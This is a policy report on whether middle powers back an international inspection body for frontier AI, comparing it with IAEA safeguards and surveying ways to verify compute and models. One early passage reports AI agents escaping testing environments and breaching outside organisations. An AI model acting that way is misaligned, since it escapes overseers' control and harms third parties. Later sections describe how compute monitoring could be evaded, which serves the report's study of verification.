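# Middle-power positions on an international inspection body for frontier AI, 2023–2026

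## What an international inspection body for AI would do, and which states count as middle powers

A proposed international body to oversee the most capable AI models is usually called an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not secretly build nuclear weapons. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, counts Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among those who have pointed to the agency as an example to follow. On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) (the Call). In it, he, the prime ministers of Finland and Norway and nineteen other signatories asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" of roughly this kind.

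A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few countries have a company that can build one, and other countries can suffer harm from models their governments have no right to examine. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that because people use and misuse AI products across borders, national rules may fail to manage the risk even inside the country that makes them. Models can also cause harm before they are released. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has admitted that its AI agents escaped from testing environments and breached outside organisations.

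Britain ran into the access problem in the same month as the Call. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, works under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In April the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. On 1 September Anthropic launched a successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners. It reportedly did not let the institute test the model first, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro took this account from the *Financial Times* and got no explanation from Anthropic; Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported the refusal. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with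 Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. In the reply ITPro printed, the spokesperson cited no legal right to see Mythos 5.1. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

The institute had voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and can withdraw. Compelled access is a legal right to see models, records or sites even if the developer objects, with a penalty for refusal.

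A foreign inspector may need consent from both a frontier developer and its home state, the state whose law governs the developer. ITPro reports that in June 2026 the United States, Anthropic's home state, placed temporary export restrictions on two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. An inspection right that binds only the company would be of little use if the home state forbade it to share the model.

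### Home states and middle powers

The most important home states are the United States and China. Their companies and laboratories released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world, according to *Capability club*, a commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). The two countries also host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity.

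A middle power is a state with diplomatic and economic weight that is neither the United States nor China. The term is older than AI, but in AI policy it is now associated with a complaint about dependence. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), a mid-sized economy can either adopt foreign frontier systems and accept that the states controlling them may cut off the service or hold back the best capabilities, or limit adoption and risk falling behind for good. The memo proposes that such economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build models together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the same premise, that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

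There is no agreed list of middle powers. ECFR names the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the signatories of the Call as all "arguably" middle powers, a qualification that matters because they include small states such as Iceland, Moldova and Estonia. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of influence. Germany and Iceland endorsed the same position by signing, but Germany would have much more influence in a future negotiation.

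Britain and France are hard to classify as middle powers because both hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, with a veto. The IAEA inspects and reports but cannot act against a state itself. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, its board can only refer a suspected breach to the Security Council. If an AI agency worked the same way, Britain and France could each block the Council's response to its findings, while Canada, Germany and Japan could not.

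Britain and France also have more at stake in AI than most middle powers. Britain has the AI Security Institute, which gives it some ability to evaluate a foreign model independently when the developer shares it. France has Mistral AI, which builds its own general-purpose models. This makes France a home state on a small scale, and an international body might one day send inspectors to Paris.

Even so, the case for counting both as middle powers is stronger. British ministers already do so. Reuters reported that in April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, spoke of working with "other" middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, places Britain beside Canada among states without the resources to keep pace with the United States and China. ECFR's *Middle powerhouse* goes further and argues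 that Britain, outside the EU and without reliable American backing, lacks the scale to resist pressure from the countries it depends on for AI. The decisive point for inspection is that neither government can examine the leading American or Chinese models without somebody else's permission, and the Mythos 5.1 episode suggests that having a well-regarded testing institute does not change that.

### Five functions under one name

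People who call for an "IAEA for AI" can mean different things. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos that found seven institutional models in the literature, with the IAEA as a recurring example of the enforcement model. Wasil finds that the phrase generally refers to a body that sets and monitors safety standards and spreads the benefits of AI. Ho and colleagues divided international rule-making into four tasks: setting norms, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They observed in 2023 that there was little international oversight or certification.

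Five functions are enough to interpret what governments have said about inspection: setting standards, evaluating models, verifying compliance, compelling access, and convening states when a model crosses a threshold. The list omits benefit-sharing, which matters a great deal to many governments, because a body could do it without inspecting anyone.

To see how the five differ, suppose a developer called Alder releases a model and declares that it scored below a dangerous level in pre-release tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. A foreign government whose hospitals run software that such a model might attack wants to know how far it can trust the declaration.

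If an international body sets standards, the declaration at least has a fixed meaning. The standard would specify which tests count, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities, and what score is dangerous. Without one, Alder can choose an easy test and report the result truthfully. But a body that only writes standards gets no information about Alder.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Here the body's own staff, or evaluators it trusts, would run the cyberattack tests on Alder's model, and the overseas government would get a score that does not come from the company. That is a large gain, but it leaves the declaration unchecked. A low score in October does not prove that Alder ran any test before the September release, or that the copy it lent to the evaluators is the copy it sells.

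Those are matters for verification, in which an outside party checks that a developer or state has kept to an agreed rule or declaration. Ho and colleagues group audits and evaluations under "monitor compliance". That is reasonable when designing an institution, but the difference matters in diplomacy because a government can support testing while avoiding verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful breakdown for Alder's case, dividing the job into declared and undeclared activity. For declared activity, verifiers confirm that the developer produced the model in the way it claims and that the evaluation results are true. For undeclared activity, they confirm that known data centres have no unexplained use and that nobody is hiding others. Alder's inspectors would want dated test records and a way to match the tested version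 to the released one, and would then have to ask whether Alder is running a second, stronger model that it never mentioned. Baker and colleagues also caution that proof that a model scored below a limit does not show that the limit was the right one, which is a question for the standard-setters.

Suppose Alder refuses. If the body depends on voluntary access, its work stops, and it can report only that it did not see the records. If access is compulsory, Alder faces a penalty, and its refusal can be used as evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation an uncooperative party can be presumed to be in violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

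Such powers exist in at least one other field. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to any member state, and it can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice, according to Wasil. Compelled access can work between states because each state consents to it in advance, when it joins the treaty, and cannot later refuse individual visits. In practice, a great power may still escape inspection. Wasil notes that when the United States accused Russian forces in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official investigation by the organisation followed.

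The last function is to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, an agreed level of model ability at which extra duties or consultations begin. If Alder's model scored above the threshold, the body would call states together to decide what to do, giving them a forum and perhaps a deadline. Convening does not supply facts, so a body with no means of evaluation or verification would have to wait for Alder to announce that its own model was dangerous.

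Official texts seldom use these names for the functions, so a reader has to identify each function from what the text describes. The functions differ roughly as follows.

| Function | Wording that includes it | Wording that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | A body writes or adopts common rules | Governments exchange best practice |
| Evaluating models | The body, or evaluators it trusts, test the model | Developers test their own models |
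| Verifying compliance | An outside party checks a declaration or rule | Developers publish protocols or report incidents |
| Compelling access | A right to see models, records or sites, with a penalty for refusal | Developers grant evaluators "sufficient access" |
| Convening states | The body calls states together at an agreed threshold | Leaders meet at regular summits |

Britain's statement to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 shows why the right-hand column is needed. In FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Foreign Secretary called for rigorous testing, for governments to have "visibility" into what AI companies do, and for a single set of global principles and standards to ensure "transparency and access". This visibility is voluntary access, which a quick reader could mistake for inspection. The speech describes it as something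 the leading companies have committed to provide, "an offer that we and they should follow through on", and proposes no institution to receive it.

### Sorting governments by what they have said

This report classifies each government's position in one of four ways. A government *endorsed* the proposal if it asked for, or agreed to explore, an institution with a verification role. It *hedged* if it backed common standards or testing but not the institution, and *refused* if it said it opposed the institution. It was *silent* if it took no public position.

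The labels are based on each government's own words, in texts it signed or statements it made. Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call as President of the European Commission, which does not commit France, whose leaders did not sign. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but his comparison does not bind the other signatories, and the text they accepted mentions neither the IAEA nor inspectors.

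The bar for "endorsed" is deliberately low because the governments agreed only to explore an institution. A government can sign, take part in every meeting and then vote against any actual design. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) makes the same point about the Call as a whole, which sets up no agency, specifies no thresholds and creates no mandatory testing regime. Asking for inspectors with a right of entry would be a much stronger position, and the record should show which governments, if any, took it.

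Exploring still has some value, because the IAEA itself acquired its functions at different times. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states agreed on its model text for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. An AI body that began with standards and meetings could also add inspectors later if its members wanted them.

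A government's silence needs the most careful interpretation. The Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the Call's first list of signatories. The list stayed open to others, so a missing name shows only that a leader had not signed by that date. The government may have objected, been waiting for an ally, or been drafting its own proposal.

France was soon promoting a text of its own. On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron convened governments and companies to support independent assessments of models and better reporting of incidents, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which relies on the Canadian prime minister's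 office, lists France but not Britain among the six states whose leaders signed the resulting Paris declaration. Both governments are classed as "hedged" rather than silent because they supported assessments and shared standards but not the institution.

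## How the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, and what inspectors could check in AI

The IAEA gets its powers from a series of documents, and a state must accept each one before inspectors gain the rights it grants. A government asked to support an AI agency on this model would need to know where these powers depend on a state's consent, and which of the IAEA's methods would still work on computer chips and AI models.

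### The Statute and the safeguards agreement

A country can join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without accepting inspections. The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature on 26 October 1956. Article III allows safeguards on a country's own nuclear programme only "at the request of a State". Safeguards are the agency's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under Article XII, inspectors "shall have access at all times to all places and data", and to any person whose job involves the materials in question. That access applies only to projects that the agency supports and to arrangements whose parties have asked it for safeguards.

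Most states make the request because another treaty obliges them to. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every party without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards and negotiate a safeguards agreement, a treaty with the IAEA that sets what the agency may inspect in that state. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the model text, which gives the agency the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. These safeguards do not cover uranium ore. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as fuel for a naval reactor, once it has made an arrangement with the agency.

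The state can also reject individual inspectors. The agency's Director General sends the government a proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality, and the government has 30 days to answer. If it objects, the agency has to propose somebody else. Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board of Governors, the 35 states that supervise the agency's work. Inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff, and the agency has to protect any commercial secrets they learn. Nuclear companies had trade secrets too, so this protection is at least a partial answer to AI developers' worry about theirs.

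### The declaration and the routine visit

The state sends the agency an initial report listing all the nuclear material its safeguards agreement covers, and must do so within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then keeps accounts and reports each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. Inspectors make ad hoc visits to check the initial report, then routine visits to compare the operator's records with the state's reports, weigh and sample the material, and test the instruments. They also fix seals to containers where the state has agreed.

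The agency's inspections are based on bookkeeping. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. Its books should show 110 kilograms. If a physical stocktake finds 109.6, the difference of 0.4 kilograms is "material unaccounted for". It may be due to plutonium stuck in the pipes, an error in the scales, or theft. Under the model agreement, the technical conclusion of an inspection gives this difference for each part of the plant and the precision of the figure, but does not certify a government's intentions.

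Routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on beforehand, and may read only certain records. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency can make some visits unannounced. Inspection time is also capped. The cap for a reactor is 50 days of one inspector's time each year, and for a plant handling plutonium it is at least 450 days.

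These checks are good at showing whether a declaration is correct but much less good at showing whether it is complete, because inspectors mostly go to places the state has declared.

### Wider access under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, is an optional supplement to a state's safeguards agreement with the agency. Under it, a state declares far more, including research that involves no nuclear material, a description of every building on its nuclear sites, exports of specialised equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. The agency may then seek access to selected places to confirm that no undeclared material or activity exists, or to resolve an inconsistency. It gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. It must give its reasons in writing and normally let the state explain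 first, and it may not check the declared information "mechanistically or systematically".

By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024. Having a protocol affects what the agency can conclude. For 31 states without one, the IAEA reported for 2024 only that their *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities, which leaves open whether they had undeclared material.

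A state can also bargain over how much of this wider access to give. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on nuclear cooperation that would let Riyadh enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. The Arms Control Association, a non-proliferation group, criticised the deal for not requiring the protocol. On 7 September, Murphy (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* that Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, called the protocol the "ideal setup" but said a bilateral agreement would give inspectors extra authority over enrichment, reprocessing (which separates plutonium from spent fuel) and uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. He described these powers as "very, very similar" to those in a protocol but did not elaborate. The details were not final, and the Board had not yet seen them.

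As Grossi described it, Saudi Arabia would accept close checks on its most sensitive declared work. He did not say whether inspectors could also visit places it has not declared, which is the part of the protocol that matters most if a government is hiding something. A country can also stop applying the protocol after accepting it, as Iran did in 2021. Iran had applied it since 2016 under a nuclear deal that unravelled after the United States left in 2018.

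### Special inspection, and what happens when a state refuses

Under the basic safeguards agreement, the agency can ask for a special inspection if it considers a state's information inadequate, with access to places and records beyond the agreed ones. The model text requires the two sides to consult, and the agency obtains the additional access "in agreement with the State". If they cannot agree, the question can go to the Board or to arbitration. If the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the government to act without delay, even while a dispute procedure is under way, but it cannot force entry.

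North Korea tested this power in 1993. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and it submitted its initial report on 4 May. Inspectors took samples at a plant in Nyongbyon that separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The government said the plant had done this only once, in 1990. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies appeared by July. The plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. Inspectors could not rule out that the country had "grams or kilograms" more plutonium than it admitted.

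The agency asked to see two sites in North Korea that it believed held nuclear waste. In September 1992 officials briefly visited one, a building under military control that seemed to have a single storey. Later information indicated that it also had a level below ground. The government refused a second visit, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The Director General answered that military status did not exempt a site if there was reason to think it relevant, and on 9 February 1993 he formally requested access under the special inspection article. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent and asked him to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

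On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, as the Statute requires. According to the United Nations, the Council voted 13 to 0 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to fulfil its obligations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June but did not admit the special inspectors. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor so hastily that the agency could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history, and in June it left the IAEA. A deal with the United States that October froze the programme until North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in December 2002. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency "has never had the complete picture" of the country's nuclear activities.

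The North Korean case supports inspection more than its ending suggests. About two months after inspectors arrived, samples from a single declared plant showed that the country's declaration was false, and the Board treated the refusal of access as a breach in itself. Everyone then knew that North Korea was hiding something, which no one could have shown without the agreement. But the agency could not find out how much plutonium there was or make anyone act on the finding.

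Iran is the current example. The Board found it in non-compliance in a resolution of 12 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month, and the agency has had no access to key facilities since. The Board did not refer the matter to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, with 23 members in favour, Russia, China and Niger against, and eight abstaining. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Before the attacks Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and nobody outside the country knows for certain what has happened to it.

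The agency's own penalties are modest. It can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials it supplied and suspend a member's privileges. These penalties would hurt a country that relies on the agency for its reactors but would have little effect on one that built its own. Referrals are also rare. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

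### States with nuclear weapons choose what to show

All of this applies to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) have "voluntary offer" agreements instead, under which they place some civilian plants under safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the agency's annual conclusion for these countries covers only "selected facilities", and the conclusion allows for material that the state has since withdrawn from safeguards. Each of the five also chooses its own version of the Additional Protocol, as the Board asked the Director General to negotiate agreements containing only the measures that each weapon state "has identified" as useful. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept checks only on particular items.

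This is because safeguards exist to detect material moving from peaceful use into bombs, and there is no such violation to detect in a state that may lawfully build bombs. The arrangement made sense for a treaty meant to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

The NPT's division between nuclear-weapon states and other states transfers badly to AI, where the concern is the most advanced developers, not newcomers. An AI agency that copied it would have its strongest rights in countries with no frontier model and its weakest in the United States and China, which would directly affect what middle powers gain from the agency. An AI agency would probably also lack enforcement powers, as the IAEA does, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

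### What there would be to inspect

Even if states consented to inspection, inspectors would still need something to check. Nuclear inspectors have the advantage that they can weigh plutonium. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board tries to distinguish what outsiders can verify about AI now, or soon, from what they cannot. The board is made up of independent scientists who advise the UN Secretary-General, and the brief presents their own views, not those of the UN.

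Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear material. The board favours checks on compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, for five reasons. Frontier AI requires it, and large data centres are hard to hide. Suppliers can withhold hardware, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Inspectors can count and measure compute, and few companies are involved, with one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. An inspector could use the manufacturer's records to trace each chip, much as the IAEA follows uranium from plant to plant. The brief acknowledges that smugglers can divert chips before installation, that someone can tamper with them, and that a developer can rent a data centre in a country outside the scheme.

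Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to find out what they are being used for. Under one scheme in the brief, a developer would notify its government or an international body before starting a large training run, and the company renting out the computers would check that notice before granting access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar scheme, in which data centres would report their usage under national law and an international agency would monitor the national regimes. Instruments might help where rivals do not trust each other's reports. The board describes tamper-detecting power meters, and monitors on the links between chips, that would transmit readings without revealing the computation. The readings could help distinguish training from other uses because chips that train one large model together exchange data constantly,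 while chips answering thousands of separate users do so far less.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have no nuclear equivalent. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. Inspectors could more realistically confirm that the weights a developer submitted for testing are the ones it uses. For this, the brief points to "confidential computing", a feature of recent chips. The developer supplies a model that the evaluator cannot see, the evaluator supplies test questions that the developer cannot see, and both agree on the code that runs them. Each side learns only the result. The board doubts that this would be secure against every attack a state could mount.

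The board thinks that outsiders can verify whether a developer followed its declared safety tests. It is much harder to establish whether those tests revealed everything the model can do. Many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify "even by their own developers", and the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not good enough to verify them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains why this problem is worse than the nuclear one: judging what an AI system can do may require abilities close to the system's own, whereas counting centrifuges does not require matching what they can do.

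Internal use is the least visible. A developer can use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it, and a data centre may look the same from outside whether the model serves employees or customers. Meters and chip counts would therefore reveal little. The brief proposes four routes: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, checks built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection looks the most useful against hidden internal use, since employees know which models they work with.

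### Which of the agency's tools transfer

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, listed 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses to judge a country's nuclear programme, and looked for a counterpart to each in model development and in compute. She considered how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could exist. Her paper takes no side on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI". Many of the tools, she notes, depend on measuring nuclear material. The several that do not are better candidates for adapting to AI.

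The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a database of public information. Software updates it twice a day with news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts then confirm or discard each item by hand. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because researchers could build one from model releases, patents and chip shipments without permission from any government or developer.

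Voluntary reporting seems moderately feasible. States already send the IAEA more trade data than they are required to, and AI developers already publish "system cards" describing a model's abilities and risks. Developers could also report misuse or the results of outside audits, but would not have to.

Krawec gives the lowest rating to the physical inventory listing, the itemised account of all the nuclear material at a plant. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential report of every chip, server and cooling system in a data centre. The technical side is well understood, but Krawec marks it down because it requires a central body with the power to make companies report, and no such body exists.

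Her ratings measure feasibility, and a tool can be feasible because it requires little of anyone. A public database would give governments information that companies had already disclosed or revealed by accident. It would help catch contradictions, since the IAEA compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and outside sources, and Krawec recommends doing the same for AI. But North Korea's declaration failed because it was an itemised account that somebody could go and check, and the closest tool to that for AI cannot exist until governments have created the agency.

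### Verifying without trust

Other researchers have asked what verification would require if governments had already agreed to limits on AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by how much consent they need from the inspected state, which is sensible given the nuclear record. A satellite image of a data centre needs no permission, a visit does, and a device inside the chip needs the cooperation of whoever designs or installs it.

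*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, covers three verification tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out large-scale training, and certifying the results of evaluations. The report considers it ideal to restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps with international approval of a developer's safety argument, but it works with limits on training compute because AI safety is not yet understood well enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did the work, restates the report for a general audience in its *Summary* (2026).

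Baker and colleagues based their division between declared and undeclared activity on the IAEA's distinction between a "correct" and a "complete" declaration. They judged each method by how likely it was to quickly detect a violation by a highly motivated major government, and by its false alarms, cost, setup time, and protection of the inspected party's secrets. This demanding test is the right one, because a method that catches only careless companies would not reassure a rival state.

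In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is more hopeful than most and concludes that workable approaches exist for some international agreements. He expects severe political obstacles, however, to detailed rules on small mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. He also argues that research now would lower the cost and security risk of a later agreement.

Experts disagree about how soon the hardware could be ready. According to the Scientific Advisory Board, optimists think that chips able to prove facts about a training run could reach production at scale in about two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it impossible. Even if the optimists are right, the devices would take years to reach enough of the world's computers, so the board would begin with self-reporting and with records that cryptography makes hard to falsify.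 The IAEA also begins with self-reporting, but it can then send inspectors. Some governments would resist such visits for more than commercial reasons. The board warns that even a data centre's location or size could reveal something of strategic value.

### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example with round figures, a treaty requires states to declare any training run that uses more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. The chips average 35 per cent of that speed, because chips in a training run never work at full speed all the time.

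Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second. Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives about 2.86 million seconds, or 33 days. Anyone who wants to detect the run before it crosses the line has about a month from the day it begins. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Chips | Time to 10^26 operations at 35% use | At 70% use |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 331 days | 165 days |
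| 100,000 | 33 days | 17 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 days | 1.7 days |

The objective in the IAEA's model agreement is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but the agreement puts no figures on either phrase. In practice, the agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The agency aims to detect the diversion of fresh material of this kind within one month.

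The 33 days are close to a deadline that nuclear inspectors already work to, but only because of the inputs chosen. With a million chips, the same run takes less time than the week's notice that inspectors give before many routine visits. Monthly reports would be too slow even for the 33-day run. If it began on 1 March, it would cross the threshold on 3 April. Under the IAEA's reporting rule, the state's report on changes during March would be due by 30 April, almost four weeks too late. Monitoring would have to be continuous, or the developer would have to give notice in advance.

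Better instruments might solve the timing problem, but the number of operations would still be an unreliable measure of how dangerous a model is. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, whereas there is no known minimum number of operations for a dangerous model. As developers find more efficient methods, they can get the same ability from fewer operations. A limit of 10^26 operations that catches the most capable models in one year may miss equally capable ones two years later, even if inspectors find perfect compliance throughout.

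The IAEA's unit of account also partly reflects how dangerous the material is. For enriched uranium, the agency uses "effective kilograms", the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne enriched to 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne enriched to 90 per cent as 810. Nobody has a formula for weighting chip operations by danger, so an operation counts the same whether it trains a weather model or a system that can break into hospital computers.

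Computing, unlike plutonium production, leaves no stock of material to inspect. Missing plutonium still exists, so inspectors can look for it years later, as they wanted to do under a building at Nyongbyon in North Korea. If nobody records a chip's operations as it performs them, all that remains is the hardware, which looks the same whatever it has been doing, and a file of weights that fits on a rack of disks. A developer could also split a training run among several data centres, each below the threshold, or improve a finished model with far less computing than the original training needed.

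Compute is still the most practical place to begin, because it is the one ingredient of frontier AI that an outsider can count. Inspectors can use it to decide where and when to look, and a large undeclared training run would be a serious finding whatever the model could do. But an agreement that relied on compute alone would leave AI inspectors in a weaker position than nuclear inspectors, because they would still have to evaluate the model itself, and would need the developer to hand it over.

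## What the UN Secretary-General has asked for, 2023 to 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea of an international AI agency in June 2023. He was still asking governments for oversight of AI in the last weeks of his second term, which ends on 31 December 2026. In 2023 he wanted an institution but said little about what it would do. By November 2026 he had a fairly specific list of tasks but did not ask for a new institution to carry them out.

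### An agency inspired by the IAEA

At a press conference in New York on 12 June 2023, Guterres said he would be "favourable" to an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today". The Australian broadcaster SBS also reported his caveat that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations" (the UN's permanent staff, which he leads). In the meantime he would set up an advisory body to prepare proposals, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023).

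A Secretary-General can make proposals, appoint advisers and host meetings, but the IAEA exists because states negotiated its Statute and then joined. Guterres could start a discussion about inspection, but governments would decide whether to act on it.

He named none of the five functions that day, although the comparison with the IAEA implies some of them. The IAEA publishes safety standards, verifies declarations and has a board that meets when a state breaks its obligations. The comparison does not imply compelled access to a company, because IAEA inspectors depend on agreements with governments, which keep some control over where the inspectors go.

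On 18 July 2023 Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from "some Member States", which he did not name, for a new UN entity. He suggested the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as models. ICAO sets safety standards for civil aviation and audits how well governments supervise their own airlines. The IPCC assesses climate research and does not carry out inspections, so a government could agree with the whole speech while wanting only a panel of scientists.

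Guterres said the entity would help countries "to establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance" and gather expertise for governments that lacked it. The reference to monitoring was the closest he came to proposing verification in 2023, but he did not say whether the entity would monitor companies or states, or what it could demand to see.

He acknowledged that powerful models were already available to the public, that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace", and that private companies had a leading role with few parallels in other strategic technologies. The last two difficulties count against the first of his three models, the IAEA, which tracks a physical material and makes its agreements with states. He did not explain how an AI agency would overcome them.

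Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the Council after him. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Clark argued that governments should not leave AI to private companies, but that sensible regulation begins with the ability to evaluate a system for a given capability or flaw. He said that there were then no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems, and that approaches that began with "grand policy ideas" and no measurements would fail. Any such agency would oversee Clark's company, so he had a stake in where regulation started. But he was right that tests should come first, because an inspector with a right of entry but no agreed test could report very little about a model.

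In the same speech, Guterres called for states to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control, but he did not ask for a treaty on frontier models. The weapons deadline shows how little a Secretary-General's timetable can do by itself. Africanews' *UN Secretary-General calls for AI regulation* (2026) reported that he was still calling for the ban at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

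### Why his advisers did not recommend an agency

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres had announced in 2023, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It preferred lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a fund to help poorer countries, and a small AI office inside the Secretariat. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, it said, states might need a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement.

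The powers the advisers held in reserve go further than anything Guterres had requested. Enforcement implies that a developer or government could not refuse to comply. But the advisers set no test for when the risks had become serious or concentrated enough to justify an agency, and did not say who would decide. A government that opposed an agency could therefore accept their whole argument and still say every year that it was too soon.

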